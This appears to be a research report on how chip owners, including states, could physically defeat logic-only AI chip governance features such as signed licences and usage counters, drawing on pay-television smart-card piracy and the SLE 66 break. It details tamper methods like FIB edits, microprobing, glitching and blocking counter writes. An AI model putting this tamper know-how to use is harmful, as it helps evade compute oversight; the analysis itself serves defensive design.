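# Invasive physical attacks on AI chip governance features built only in logic

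## What governance logic on a chip does, and what the chip's owner can do to it

AI chip governance means building controls on the use of artificial intelligence into the processors it runs on. Developers train the leading AI models on many thousands of specialised processors called AI accelerators, and only a few companies can make the best ones, so a government, or a group of governments under a treaty, might control AI through the chips. A chip could count the work it does, so that an inspector can compare the total with a declared limit, or it could stop working unless an outside body keeps renewing its permission. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed renewable operating licences, at first to enforce American export controls and later, perhaps, to support international agreements on AI training.

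Any such scheme restrains the chip's owner, who can take the chip apart. The law may deter a company from tampering, but it may not deter a state. If it doesn't, the scheme's only protection is the physical difficulty of defeating it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that covert evasion could bring large economic or military advantages, which gives both governments and companies a strong motive to try.

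The cheapest controls are logic-only, meaning that they consist entirely of ordinary transistors and wiring, like the rest of the chip, and need no special packaging, sensor or manufacturing step. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, estimates that a circuit that can check a licence needs about 40,000 transistors, compared with the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 accelerator. Such a circuit needs no battery and does not interfere with cooling. A sealed enclosure, by contrast, has to let heat and very fast data connections through its walls, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an outstanding challenge. However, a logic-only feature cannot detect that somebody has opened the package.

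### Licences and usage counters

A licence is a short message with a digital signature. The authorising body signs it with a private key, a secret number that the body keeps, and the chip holds the matching public key to verify the signature. The public key cannot produce signatures, so reading it out of the chip does not help an owner forge a licence.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out the procedure step by step for a version that would run in firmware, the low-level software on a chip's own small control processors. Each licence names one chip, carries a licence number and grants an allowance. Petrie's example grants 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which is about a week of work at 1.7 billion cycles a second. At start-up the chip looks in its memory for a licence and runs four checks:

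- The device number in the licence matches the chip's own.
- The licence number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already accepted.
- The allowance is a sensible figure (not negative, for instance).
- The signature verifies against the public key.

If a licence passes, the chip records its number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. Every clock cycle subtracts one from the meter. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence.

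The meter in this procedure is a usage counter. A counter can also stand alone, keeping a total for an inspector to read without being able to halt anything. In that case it should be monotonic, meaning it is designed so that nobody can turn it back. Clock cycles are a crude measure of use because they measure how long a chip ran, not what it ran. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and the aim was only to switch chips on or off.

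Numbered licences work only if the chip keeps a reliable record of the numbers it has already accepted. Petrie's 2025 design removes that need with a nonce, a number used once. The circuit generates a random nonce, the owner passes it to the authorising body, and the body returns a licence valid only for that nonce. Petrie calculates that with 128-bit nonces, the chance of a new one matching any of 36 trillion earlier approved ones is about one in 10<sup>25</sup>. The allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on, so even a distant chip stops by itself if nobody sends it a licence. The weak point is now the random number generator, because an owner who can make it repeat a nonce can reuse an old licence.

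The cryptography in both designs is sound as far as anyone knows, but an attacker with the chip in a lab has little reason to attack it. The result of the check is a signal on a wire that allows the rest of the chip to run. Petrie's own list of attacks on the 2024 design includes tampering with the meter's signal wires and disabling the halting mechanism, neither of which requires forging a signature.

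### Where the keys and counts sit

A designer has roughly four places to keep a key or a count, and they fail in different ways.

The public key can be hardwired, as in Petrie's 2025 design. The circuit's pattern then encodes the key, and every chip made from the same production masks carries the same one. The owner can read a hardwired key by imaging the chip, but reading a public key gains them nothing. They can replace the key only by altering the circuit. Doing so would defeat the licensing completely, since the chip would then accept licences signed by the owner.

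Antifuses are one-time-programmable cells that store a bit by permanently breaking down a thin insulator. They suit values that differ from chip to chip or must never decrease. Petrie estimates that 2,000 antifuse bits would be enough to count daily licences for five years. Many existing chips instead have eFuses, in which a current breaks a connection, and use them to record the oldest firmware version the chip may run. Petrie's 2024 design would use spare eFuses to count licences, but there might be only tens or hundreds of them, so each licence would have to last longer.

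An antifuse is hard to reset, but an attacker may only need to stop it from being written. Writing the cell takes a high voltage, and Petrie concedes in a footnote that the source of that voltage may be open to attack. If the write fails, the count stays the same. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), describes a similar attack on early smart cards, which took their programming voltage through a separate contact. Cardholders who covered that contact with sticky tape stopped the card from deducting value, which gave them unlimited calls on some payphone cards. Anderson advises programmers of PIN counters to change the counter first, check that it has changed, and only then continue, and the same advice applies to licences.

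The natural place for the running allowance is volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. The owner then has no saved value to restore, so an attacker has to interfere with the count while the chip is running. An honest user loses whatever allowance remained at shutdown.

External flash, a separate rewritable memory chip on the circuit board, is the weakest place to store a count. The owner can copy its contents while a licence is unused, let the chip use up the licence, and then write the old contents back. Signing the record does not prevent this, because the old record also has a valid signature. Flash is adequate for storing licences the chip has not yet used, or firmware the chip verifies before running it.

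Some designs store a secret on the chip, which makes them vulnerable to an owner who can read it. Petrie sketches a variant in which the chip and the authorising body share a symmetric key, which is used both to make licences and to check them. The variant is a precaution against quantum computers, which might break today's public-key methods. The key would be stored in antifuses. An owner who recovers it can make licences for that chip and every other chip with the same key.

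### The chip as a physical object

The die at the centre of an accelerator is a piece of silicon about the size of a large postage stamp. The transistors lie in a thin layer at one face. Above them the manufacturer builds insulated layers of metal wiring, and short vertical connections called vias join each layer to the next. The finest wires run closest to the transistors, and the thickest, which distribute power, run at the top. Anderson describes the security chips of 2007 as typically having seven metal layers. A leading processor today has more than a dozen.

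Manufacturers mount the die of a large processor face down. Solder bumps connect its top metal layer to the package underneath, and the bare silicon of its backside faces up toward the cooler. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each made of several memory dies, sit beside the processor die in the same package. The package sits on a circuit board along with voltage regulators, network chips and the flash memory that holds the firmware.

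Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider putting governance logic on the accelerator die, in the memory stacks, in the network controller or in a management module on the board. They judge the accelerator die the hardest to tamper with, since signals that never leave the silicon are much harder to modify, while a plug-in module on the board is easy to replace and easier to feed false readings.

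Many smart cards have a shield of fine wires over the front of the chip, which a probe coming from above has to get through. An accelerator's chip is mounted face down, so someone who lifts the lid reaches the back instead, with only silicon between the tool and the transistors. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting chip designs with secret keys, says that chips have little or no protection on the back.

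### Opening, imaging, probing and rewiring

Decapsulation removes a chip's package to expose the die. Acid dissolves plastic packages, and the metal lids of larger processors come off mechanically. This step reveals little information by itself, but almost every other physical attack begins with it. Chips often survive it, and computer enthusiasts remove the lids of desktop processors to cool them better and keep using them. Still, *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) warns that the process can ruin the device and any data in it. An accelerator's package also contains the memory stacks and the path for heat, which an attacker must preserve if the chip is to do useful work afterwards.

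A chip's owner can recover its design by delayering and imaging it. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 research papers on reverse engineering hardware, describes the usual sequence. Analysts remove the die's layers one at a time and take thousands of small, overlapping images of each with a scanning electron microscope. Software joins the images, aligns the layers, and identifies the wires, vias and transistors. The result is a netlist, a complete list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. Any numbers hardwired into the chip can be recovered too. The process destroys the chip, and analysts usually need more than one because a mistake in removing one layer can damage the next. The equipment costs millions of dollars.

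Microprobing means touching fine needles to a die's internal wires while the chip runs. The Cambridge lecture slides *Tamper resistance and hardware security* (2010) describe its use as observing, manipulating and interfering with the device. The classic target is a bus, the set of wires over which a processor moves its data. According to *Tamper Resistance*, a recording from a single bus wire can be enough to reconstruct a cryptographic key if the chip does nothing to mask the computation. The chip has to keep working throughout, and usually does. Needles are far wider than the wires of a modern chip, so attackers often have to build a larger contact pad for the needle first. A chip under needles can't go back into a data centre, so microprobing is useful for extracting information from a chip but seldom for unlocking it permanently.

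A focused ion beam, or FIB, images, cuts and deposits material on a die with a fine beam of ions. It can cut a wire, join two wires that the designer kept apart, or bring a buried signal up to a pad where a needle can reach it. Laboratories routinely use it to test corrections to prototype chips. The chip's owner could use it to cut the wire that halts the chip, or tie that wire permanently to "allowed". If the edit goes well, the chip survives and the change stays in place with no further equipment. Published costs differ widely because some are for buying a FIB and others for renting one. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* puts ion-beam attacks at more than $100,000, while Anderson reports that one can rent a FIB for about $100 an hour. Petrie counters that the most common type of FIB, which uses gallium ions, cannot resolve the smallest features of the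 chips in question.

### Attacks that leave the die intact

An attacker with physical access can also attack the chip without touching its circuit. In voltage glitching, the attacker briefly disturbs the power supply so that the chip makes an error at a chosen step. In the common version, which Petrie and Aarne describe, the attacker replaces the firmware with a modified copy, then glitches the chip as it checks the signature so that the check passes when it should fail. In power analysis, the attacker measures the current the chip draws while using a secret key and works out the key from the pattern.

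Anderson's chapter calls attacks of this kind non-invasive, and those that break through the chip's protective surface layer invasive. It places semi-invasive attacks, which remove the package but leave the surface layer intact, between the two. The usual example is shining a laser on a transistor to switch it or read its state. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* instead counts laser attacks as invasive because the attacker has to open the package.

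Glitching and invasive attacks are worth separating because the defences differ. A designer can defend against glitching in logic by repeating a check, varying its timing or adding a circuit that detects the disturbance. Against an ion beam, the designer can do little in logic beyond duplicating the circuit or placing it where it is hard to reach. The costs also differ, because once someone has worked out a reliable glitch, a small circuit on the board might repeat it at every start-up without a laboratory.

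### Reading, editing and the cost of the next chip

A read attack extracts stored data or design information and often destroys the chip. An edit attack changes a chip's circuits and leaves it working. Delayering is always a read attack, but a focused ion beam (FIB) can be used for either.

An attack also has a one-off cost to develop, which includes ruined samples, months of analysis and failed attempts, and a per-chip cost to apply to each further chip. Anderson's figures for smart cards show how much the two can differ. Chinese firms charged about 30 cents a gate for reverse engineering, so copying a 100,000-gate card into a simulator cost $30,000. Once the attacker understood one card of a type, the only cost of cloning another was extracting its memory.

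For edit attacks the chips that break belong in the sum as well. Suppose an owner spends *F* on development and wants *N* unlocked chips, each edit costs *c*, a chip is worth *V*, and a fraction *p* of edits succeed while the rest destroy the chip. The average cost of an unlocked chip is then

*F*/*N* + *c*/*p* + *V*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that development costs $10 million spread over 10,000 chips, each edit costs $2,000, each chip is worth $30,000 and 80 per cent of edits succeed. The three terms are then $1,000 for development, $2,500 for laboratory work and $7,500 for breakage. Breakage costs more than the other two combined, which suggests that a defender gains more by making edits likely to fail than by making them slow.

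A class break is an attack on one sample that yields a cheap way to defeat every chip of the same design. It matters more than the breaking of a single chip because training a leading AI model takes many accelerators. Petrie therefore sets the security goal as preventing the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. *Tamper Resistance* illustrates class breaks with pay-television. Subscriber cards often shared one secret key, so anyone who extracted it could make any number of counterfeits, whereas a thief who broke a bank card could steal only from that account.

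By the same reasoning, the value of a destructive read attack depends on which keys the chip holds. If all chips share a secret licensing key, one successful read unlocks them all, even though it destroys the sample. If each chip has its own secret key, the read yields only the key of the destroyed chip. That key may still be useful where chips sign reports about themselves, because the owner could sign as the destroyed chip and hide its absence. If the chip holds only a public key, there is no secret to extract, and the netlist is useful mainly for planning edits to the chip or finding a design flaw. Keeping secrets off the chip therefore does not stop a determined owner, but it tends to force the owner to attack every chip individually, unless the netlist reveals an easier method.

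### The owner as attacker

Security engineers have long classified attackers by their resources. When IBM launched a tamper-resistant processor for banks in 1991, it divided attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders, and funded organisations that could assemble teams of specialists with the most advanced tools. Anderson considers this scheme dated because clever outsiders now rent equipment that only funded organisations used to have.

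A state that owns AI chips ranks at the top of any such scale and has advantages that IBM's classes leave out. It has failure-analysis laboratories, where chip makers and research institutes find out why parts fail, and these contain the microscopes and ion beams an attacker needs. It possesses the chips legally, so no alarm or guard interrupts the work. It can spend years on the attack and destroy hundreds of samples to learn how to alter the rest. CNAS acknowledges that commercial security features are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that even FIPS 140-3, the American standard for tamper-resistant cryptographic modules, did not explicitly include nation-states in its scope.

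A state's options for attacking its chips depend heavily on whether it must hide the work. CNAS separates covertly adversarial settings from openly adversarial ones. A government that has signed a treaty and expects inspectors has to account for missing samples and opened packages, while one that never signed or has decided to ignore the treaty can work in the open. The main threat Petrie considers is a clandestine non-state project with a billion dollars to spend, and he treats a state openly unlocking its chips as the more ambitious case.

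*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the most explicit grading of attackers for AI chips, in three tiers. Tier 1 is commercial actors avoiding licence costs or reporting duties. Their attacks are mostly logical, such as modifying firmware or exploiting flaws in the licence check, and existing techniques can in principle deal with them. Tier 2 is well-resourced non-state actors in permissive jurisdictions, who could realistically use power analysis and voltage glitching. Tier 3 is nation-states with specialised laboratories. Ansari accepts that they can edit circuits with a focused ion beam, open and probe chips, and reverse engineer a whole design.

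Ansari then argues that the physical attacks of Tier 3 "do not scale", because editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a very capable state. Ansari sees a more serious danger in a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which would reach a whole production run. Ansari concludes that defeating the protection should cost Tiers 1 and 2 more than complying would, and that attacks by Tier 3 should leave evidence, a standard the paper calls tamper-evident assurance.

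This claim is important, but Ansari gives no cost per chip for it. It applies only to work that an attacker must repeat on every chip, so it does not cover a read attack that ends in a class break. Even for edits, the claim is not obviously right. If an edit took ten hours of instrument time (a figure chosen only for illustration), 10,000 chips would need 100,000 hours, which twenty instruments running day and night would complete in about seven months. A state might well accept that, but it probably would not if each edit took a thousand hours or if most attempts destroyed the chip.

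There is little public evidence on chips this complex. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* reported no known public disclosure, as of 2021, of an ion-beam attack on a mobile phone's main processor, which resembles an AI accelerator more closely than a smart card does. This gives Ansari's position some support, but not much, because the organisations best equipped for such attacks have little reason to publish them. Attackers have documented their costs and results far more fully for smaller and older chips.

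## Smart cards: microprobing of pay-television and security chips

The longest record of such attacks comes from satellite television. From the late 1980s, broadcasters scrambled their channels and sent each subscriber a smart card, a plastic card with a single chip containing a small processor and memory. The card served a purpose similar to the one proposed for licensing circuits in AI chips. The broadcaster controlled remotely whether the card worked, but the card sat in the customer's home, and many customers wanted to defeat it.

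*Copyright and DRM*, another chapter of Anderson's *Security Engineering* (2020), explains how pay-television cards worked. The broadcaster sent control messages along with the scrambled picture. The card combined these with a secret master key to compute a control word, a short key that the set-top box used to unscramble the next moment of the programme. Kuhn's *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems* reports that in VideoCrypt, the system behind Sky's British channels, the card produced 60 bits every two and a half seconds. All the cards working on a channel produced the same output, so an attacker who had one card's secrets could imitate the rest.

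The broadcaster could also disable a card remotely if its holder had not paid. Sending individual permissions to millions of subscribers would have taken days over the slow channel available, so broadcasters mostly let cards run by default and sent messages to disable them. Hobbyists responded with blockers, which filtered out any message addressed to their own card. A customer with a blocker could cancel the subscription and keep watching. Petrie's licences for AI chips avoid this weakness because they expire unless they are renewed.

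The law helped create demand for forged cards. Broadcasters usually held film rights for only one or two countries, but their satellites covered a continent. *Tamper Resistance* recounts that when *Star Trek* was encrypted in 1993, viewers in some countries, including Germany, had no legal way to buy it, and students there began looking for weaknesses. Ireland and Canada had no law against selling forged cards (Canada passed one in 2002), so pirates could sell them openly there. Once broadcasters had fixed the easy vulnerabilities, the pirates began attacking the chip itself.

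### Opening and reading a card

In 1999, Oliver Kömmerling, who worked at a German chip-security firm, and Markus Kuhn of Cambridge University described the pirates' methods in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors*. They reported that attackers had already reverse engineered almost every type of card processor used in European pay television. The chips were simple by later standards. Most had two metal layers and features between half a micrometre and one micrometre wide, which an ordinary optical microscope can resolve.

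An attacker dissolved the package, wired the bare chip into a test socket and photographed its surface to find the bus. Reading each memory cell separately is rarely practical, but everything the processor uses has to cross the bus, so the attacker opened tiny windows in the chip's protective coating and touched the bus wires with needles. The bus usually had more than twenty wires and the attacker only two to four needles, so the attacker repeated the same transaction many times, recorded a few wires on each run and combined the recordings.

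A complete probing workstation cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a high-end one over a hundred thousand. Kömmerling and Kuhn thought a patient attacker could buy the tools second-hand for less than ten thousand.

The method depends on the card accepting the same message repeatedly. A counter of past transactions would have prevented this, but some cards handled over a thousand exchanges an hour, and their rewritable memory wore out after between 10,000 and a million writes. At that rate, updating the counter would have worn out its memory cells within ten hours to six weeks. A counter in volatile memory would not have helped, because the attacker could reset it by cutting the power. Usage counters on AI chips face the same wear limit if they use rewritable memory, which is a good reason to write to permanent memory only when a new licence arrives.

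Broadcasters stored many keys and algorithm variants in each card and switched between them every few weeks, so that a needle on the bus would pick up only the current set. Kömmerling defeated this with an attack called memory linearisation. The attacker damages the small circuit that lets the processor jump between parts of its program. The processor then steps through its memory from end to end, and every stored value crosses the bus, including keys the broadcaster has not yet activated.

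To guard against tampering, some programmers had their cards compute a checksum over the whole memory after every reset. This made microprobing easier because it sent the entire contents across the bus. Kömmerling and Kuhn concluded that designers should learn to carry out attacks before they design defences.

Linearisation also shows how little of a chip an attacker may need to alter. Breaking one connection in the instruction decoder defeated a scheme that used many keys and algorithms. An attack on an AI chip's licensing circuit could be just as localised, but the rest of the accelerator would have to keep working correctly afterwards.

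### From one laboratory to a market of clones

Probing a card took hours or weeks in a laboratory, but pirates' customers did not need access to one. Kömmerling and Kuhn had repeatedly seen attackers in the pirate market begin with invasive reverse engineering, then use what they learned to develop cheaper, faster attacks that left the card undamaged. An attacker who had prepared such an attack for a given processor and software version could usually repeat it on another card within seconds. Pirates also sold clone cards loaded with the extracted secrets.

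The trade in pirate cards grew quickly, and by mid-1995 Sky was losing 5 per cent of its revenue to it. Most of the cards were sold by mail order from Dublin. Kuhn concluded that pirates will reverse engineer any security chip "within weeks" if they expect a million dollars in profit. By the late 1990s some pirates were hiring commercial reverse-engineering laboratories that normally looked for patent infringements in competitors' chips.

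Two lawsuits concerned a better-equipped laboratory. In one, the French broadcaster Canal Plus accused NDS, a card-security company in Rupert Murdoch's media group, of cracking its cards at a laboratory in Haifa and arranging for a hacker website to publish the code. CNN Money's *Satellite Espionage?* (2003) reports that cheap counterfeit cards flooded Italy in late 1999, and that the pre-tax losses of Telepiu, Canal Plus's Italian service, rose from $187 million in 1999 to $255 million in 2000. Canal Plus claimed more than $1 billion in damages. Next TV's *Canal Plus* reports that NDS called the charges "outrageous and baseless".

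The American broadcaster EchoStar made a similar accusation, and its case went to a jury in 2008. NDS engineers from Haifa testified that they had found the weakness in EchoStar's cards to learn how to protect their own products, but denied leaking it (Next TV, *Judge Temporarily Halts Echostar-NDS Group Trial, Admonishes CEO*). The rest of the evidence was poor. Zetter (2008) writes in *From the Eye of a Legal Storm, Murdoch's Satellite-TV Hacker Tells All* that the trial came down to admitted pirates on both sides accusing each other of lying.

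The jury found against NDS under the federal Communications Act and California's penal code, but cleared it of racketeering and of violating the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. EchoStar had reportedly sought up to $1 billion. The amended judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *Echostar Satellite, et al v. NDS Group PLC, et al* (2012) awarded EchoStar $1,500 in statutory damages plus a few hundred dollars, and awarded NDS almost $18 million in legal fees. The courts did not establish that NDS caused the wave of piracy, but NDS did admit that a corporate laboratory had broken into cards that a rival had designed to resist such attacks.

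The piracy forced EchoStar to replace more than 9 million cards, according to Satellite Today (2008). New cards usually cost several dollars each, so replacing them would have cost tens of millions of dollars.

### New cards and remote countermeasures

Broadcasters put the expensive descrambling circuits in a set-top box meant to last for years, and the secrets in a smart card so that they could replace it by post. Even so, *Copyright and DRM* says that operators did not want to issue new cards more than once a year, since subscriptions usually brought in less than $20 a month. Pirates were offering clones of a new card within months. During the Canal Plus dispute, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that NDS itself maintained that anyone could hack any smart card left in the field long enough.

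Between releases of new cards, broadcasters attacked the clones remotely. They bought pirate cards, looked for any difference from genuine ones, and transmitted messages that genuine cards would run as small programs. If a clone computed a different answer, even because of an accidental timing difference, it produced the wrong control word and the picture stayed scrambled.

DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster, carried out the best-known countermeasure on 21 January 2001. Its "H" cards, issued from late 1996 to early 1999, had become easy to reprogram, and pirates made hacked cards read-only so that DirecTV could not repair or damage them over the air. DirecTV then began adding a few bytes at a time to the H cards and setting its receivers to reject any card without the latest addition, so pirates had to copy each one to keep their customers connected. According to The Register's *DirecTV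 attacks hacked smart cards* (2001), the pirates worked out after 63 updates that the fragments formed a program able to disable their cards. DirecTV triggered it on what pirates called Black Sunday, writing an endless loop into the cards' write-once memory.

The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that DirecTV's countermeasure disabled hundreds of thousands of cards. It also quoted the company's spokesman calling such measures "a short-term solution", and he was right. Pirates who used a personal computer to imitate a card were reportedly unaffected, and hacked versions of the next generation of cards were already on sale. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* reported that dozens of websites were soon offering repairs and workarounds.

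Better key management might have achieved more than either kind of response. Kuhn proposed giving each card ten keys, one from each of ten groups of thirty. Suppose pirates open 20 cards. The chance that they have any given key in a group is 1 − (29/30)<sup>20</sup>, or about 49 per cent. The broadcaster can still reach a genuine card safely as long as one of its ten keys remains secret, so it has to replace only the fraction

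(1 − (29/30)<sup>20</sup>)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.08 per cent.

With five million subscribers, that is about 4,000 cards. The scheme makes the contents of an opened chip less valuable, though it doesn't make the chip harder to open. It would suit any AI licensing design that has to keep shared secrets on the chip.

### What Kömmerling and Kuhn proposed

Several defences in the 1999 paper need only ordinary circuitry. One was a randomised internal clock, which kept an attacker from predicting when the processor would reach a particular instruction. This helps more against glitching and power analysis than against microprobing. Another was a program counter (the circuit that tracks the next instruction) too short to cover the whole memory. Without regular jumps the processor would reset, which blocks linearisation, and a simple ion-beam edit could not restore the counter's missing range.

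Manufacturers need a test circuit to access a chip's internal signals and check that it works. Card makers usually disabled this circuit afterwards by blowing a fuse, but attackers reconnected the fuse and used the circuit to dump the memory. Kömmerling and Kuhn also recommended putting essential parts of the test circuit in the strip between neighbouring chips on the wafer, where the saw destroys them when it separates the chips.

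The most useful idea for AI chips is to make the chip depend on its alarm. An attacker can disable an ordinary sensor by cutting its output or its power. Kömmerling and Kuhn instead designed a clock-frequency sensor that the chip had to trigger successfully during every start-up. If the sensor was dead, the reset never finished and the processor did not run. Bypassing it would take many edits, while bypassing a conventional alarm might take only one. A licensing circuit that sends its result over a single "allowed" wire has the same weakness as a conventional alarm. A designer can likewise reduce that weakness by making the chip's normal operation depend on the circuit at many points.

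One generation of Sky's cards had a second chip that handled the cryptography. This chip always computed the control word and passed it to the main processor, which then determined whether to release it. Hackers bypassed that check by tapping the connection between the two chips. Kuhn shows a version of the attack that used a knife, a 1-millimetre drill and conductive silver ink.

Despite all these proposals, Kömmerling and Kuhn saw "no really effective short-term protection" against careful invasive tampering with a focused ion beam (FIB). FIB workstations already cost less than half a million dollars, more than a hundred organisations had one, and companies rented them out for a few hundred dollars an hour. A smart card also could not protect its secrets by erasing them when it detected tampering, because it had no battery to power the erasure and an attacker could disable the mechanism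 before switching the card on.

### The Infineon SLE 66

Card chips improved considerably over the next decade. Christopher Tarnovsky was a former satellite pirate who had worked for NDS and then set up his own chip-analysis business. His 2009 slides, *What The Hell Is Inside There?*, described an older generation of chips from Infineon, Motorola and ST as "easily probed" and "easily glitched", and listed Infineon's SLE 66P/PE among the newer chips. In February 2010 he announced at the Black Hat security conference near Washington that he had broken the SLE 66PE.

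Infineon sold the family for several purposes, including as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip that holds encryption keys in many personal computers. Tarnovsky praised its protection, and CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked* quotes him as saying that the chip was "like a ticking time bomb if you don't do something right". A mesh of fine wires covered the circuit, and breaking them would disable the chip. The chip had light sensors. It encrypted data everywhere except in the processing core, where instructions have to run unencrypted, and its software also contained traps.

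He began by buying chips in bulk for pennies apiece. He stripped some layer by layer, photographed the layers, and stacked the images in Photoshop to plan a route through an intact chip. He then used an ion beam to bridge the mesh's circuits so that he could make holes about three micrometres across without setting off the alarm. Finally, he placed a needle on the data bus inside the core.

Published accounts differ on how long Tarnovsky took to crack the TPM chip. GCN's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010) and CBS News give six months, while Wilson's *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (2010) gives about nine. GCN also reports that the reverse engineering would cost about $200,000 commercially, and that Tarnovsky, having worked out the technique, could reach the core and data of another chip in six or seven hours. He told Wilson that electron-microscope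 time cost $350 an hour and that most of the delay came from his own learning, not from the vendor's defences.

These numbers fit the distinction between one-off and per-chip costs. If all six or seven hours were rented time at $350 an hour, each further chip would cost roughly $2,100 to $2,450, about a hundredth of the development cost. At that speed, twenty instruments running day and night could process 10,000 chips in four to five months. This is evidence against the assumption that expert physical work must stay slow after the first success, but it is not a forecast for AI accelerators, which are far more complex.

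Tarnovsky said he could obtain every key and secret stored on the chip. He had extracted almost all the code from a TPM and had also dumped data from the licensing chips in products such as Microsoft's Xbox 360. He still had questions about how the SLE 66 worked. He expected the technique to work on the whole Infineon family but had not tried it on other manufacturers' chips.

Tarnovsky said Infineon first told him that what he had done was impossible, then stopped responding when he sent video and code. The company told CBS News that it had known from its own testing that such an attack was possible, but that the skill required would limit the number of users affected. Joerg Borchert, a vice president at the company, said, "The risk is manageable, and you are just attacking one computer." The Trusted Computing Group, which sets the TPM standard, replied that it had never claimed physical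 attacks were impossible for someone with enough time, equipment and money.

Borchert's defence is reasonable for a laptop, whose TPM holds only that laptop's keys. But it fails for chips that all share one secret, because a successful attack on one chip compromises all of them (a class break).

### How a shield works, and how attackers get past it

The mesh on the SLE 66 is an active shield, a layer of monitored wires over the circuit. According to *Tamper Resistance*, the chip maker STM pioneered the idea in 1995 with a single sensor line that zigzagged between grounded lines in the top metal layer. Drilling or scraping through would break the sensor line or short it to its neighbour. The chip checked the line as soon as it had power, and overwrote its keys if it found a fault.

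Early versions of the mesh were badly executed. On one chip, Kömmerling and Kuhn found that the bus ran several micrometres beyond the edge of the mesh, where an attacker could probe it. In another mesh, some lines were connected at only one end, so an attacker could cut them without being detected. The worst flaw was that a breach only set a flag, and the card's software had to check the flag and erase the memory. If an attacker had already disabled the instruction decoder, the software could not respond.

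A well-made mesh is fairly effective against needles alone, so attackers turned to ion beams. A beam is much finer than the gaps between a mesh's wires, so an operator can drill between two of them, fill the hole with metal and bring a buried signal up to a small pad on the surface. Where the gap is too tight, the operator can cut a window in the mesh and lay new metal around it to reconnect the broken wires, much as Tarnovsky bridged the circuits on the SLE 66. Sometimes holding the sensor line at its expected voltage from outside is enough. The chip cannot react to any of this while its power is off.

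Later designs made each step harder. Manufacturers used several sensor lines and ran real signals through them, so attackers could no longer hold one line at a fixed voltage and had to repair every wire they cut. Some added coatings of silicon carbide or boron nitride, which force attackers to work slowly or risk damaging the chip through charge build-up. Designers also began using software to scatter the processor's logic across the chip instead of laying it out in recognisable blocks, which made it difficult to know where to drill.

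The cost of a shield depends on whether the chip's top metal layer has spare room. If it does, the factory can make the shield with the wiring steps it already performs. If not, the chip needs another metal layer, which repeats a familiar process but requires more masks and adds time to every wafer. Protective coatings, by contrast, require an additional material. Even the simplest shield is a tamper sensor, so it strictly falls outside the logic-only category, although a chip maker can build one without special packaging.

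Kömmerling and Kuhn give no price for a mesh, and the time and money it adds to an attack are also hard to isolate. An attacker might break an unprotected card of the 1990s with second-hand equipment worth less than $10,000, whereas an expert with an ion beam needed six to nine months to break the SLE 66. The mesh accounts for only part of that difference, since the newer chip also had encrypted memory, light sensors and software traps. Tarnovsky needed less than a working day to get past all these defences on each additional SLE 66.

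A shield might nevertheless deter attackers more on an accelerator than on a card. Tarnovsky could afford to ruin many chips because each cost pennies, whereas broken accelerators could easily cost an attacker more than the laboratory work. But a large processor already uses its top metal, where a shield would go, for power and package connections, and an attacker can avoid the shield by working through the exposed back of the chip. Kömmerling and Kuhn warned in 1999 that access through the back would soon become common enough for designers to take into account.

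### From cards to accelerators

Pay television most closely resembles AI licensing in the attacker's position. The attacker holds the chip legally, or at least undisturbed, can buy more samples, and gains something every day the protection stays broken. If anything, the comparison understates the threat to AI chips, since a state that wants to train advanced AI has a stronger motive than a pirate hoping for a million dollars. Time also favours the attacker in both cases. Broadcasters survived by replacing a card worth a few dollars, but a circuit inside an accelerator has to last as long as the accelerator, and replacing it means replacing a processor worth tens of thousands of dollars that its owner may not want to give back.

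Broadcasters had two other advantages that an AI licensing authority would lack. Pirates sold to the public, so broadcasters could buy the clones and study them, whereas a state would keep its modified chips to itself. Pirates' customers also still needed the broadcaster's signal, through which DirecTV could disable hacked cards, whereas an accelerator with its halting mechanism cut out needs nothing further from the authority.

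Pay-television cards differ from AI accelerators in how easily they can be cloned, and the difference favours the defender. A card supplied only a few bytes every couple of seconds, which any cheap processor with the right key could do, so a pirate lost nothing by destroying the original card while probing it. An accelerator is valuable for the computing it does, and information read from one chip cannot produce another. An owner who finds no secret worth copying usually has to alter each accelerator and keep it working. Pay-television pirates seldom faced that problem, so their success rate is little guide to how hard it is.

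Signed usage reports are more vulnerable. An owner who extracts an accelerator's signing key without destroying the chip can forge its reports on an ordinary computer, much as pirates imitated DirecTV's cards, while the accelerator does undeclared work.

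## FPGA keys read through the back of the chip

To forge usage reports, an owner has to extract an accelerator's signing key and keep the accelerator working. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin have used lasers to do something close to this on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips whose circuits the customer defines by loading a file called the bitstream. An FPGA loses the bitstream when the power goes off and reloads it from external flash at every start-up. To stop competitors from copying the file, the customer encrypts it and stores the key inside the FPGA, where no command can read the key back.

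FPGAs resemble AI accelerators more closely than smart cards do. Many are large chips that sit face down in their packages, and their manufacturers have built in defences against physical attack.

### Why the back is exposed

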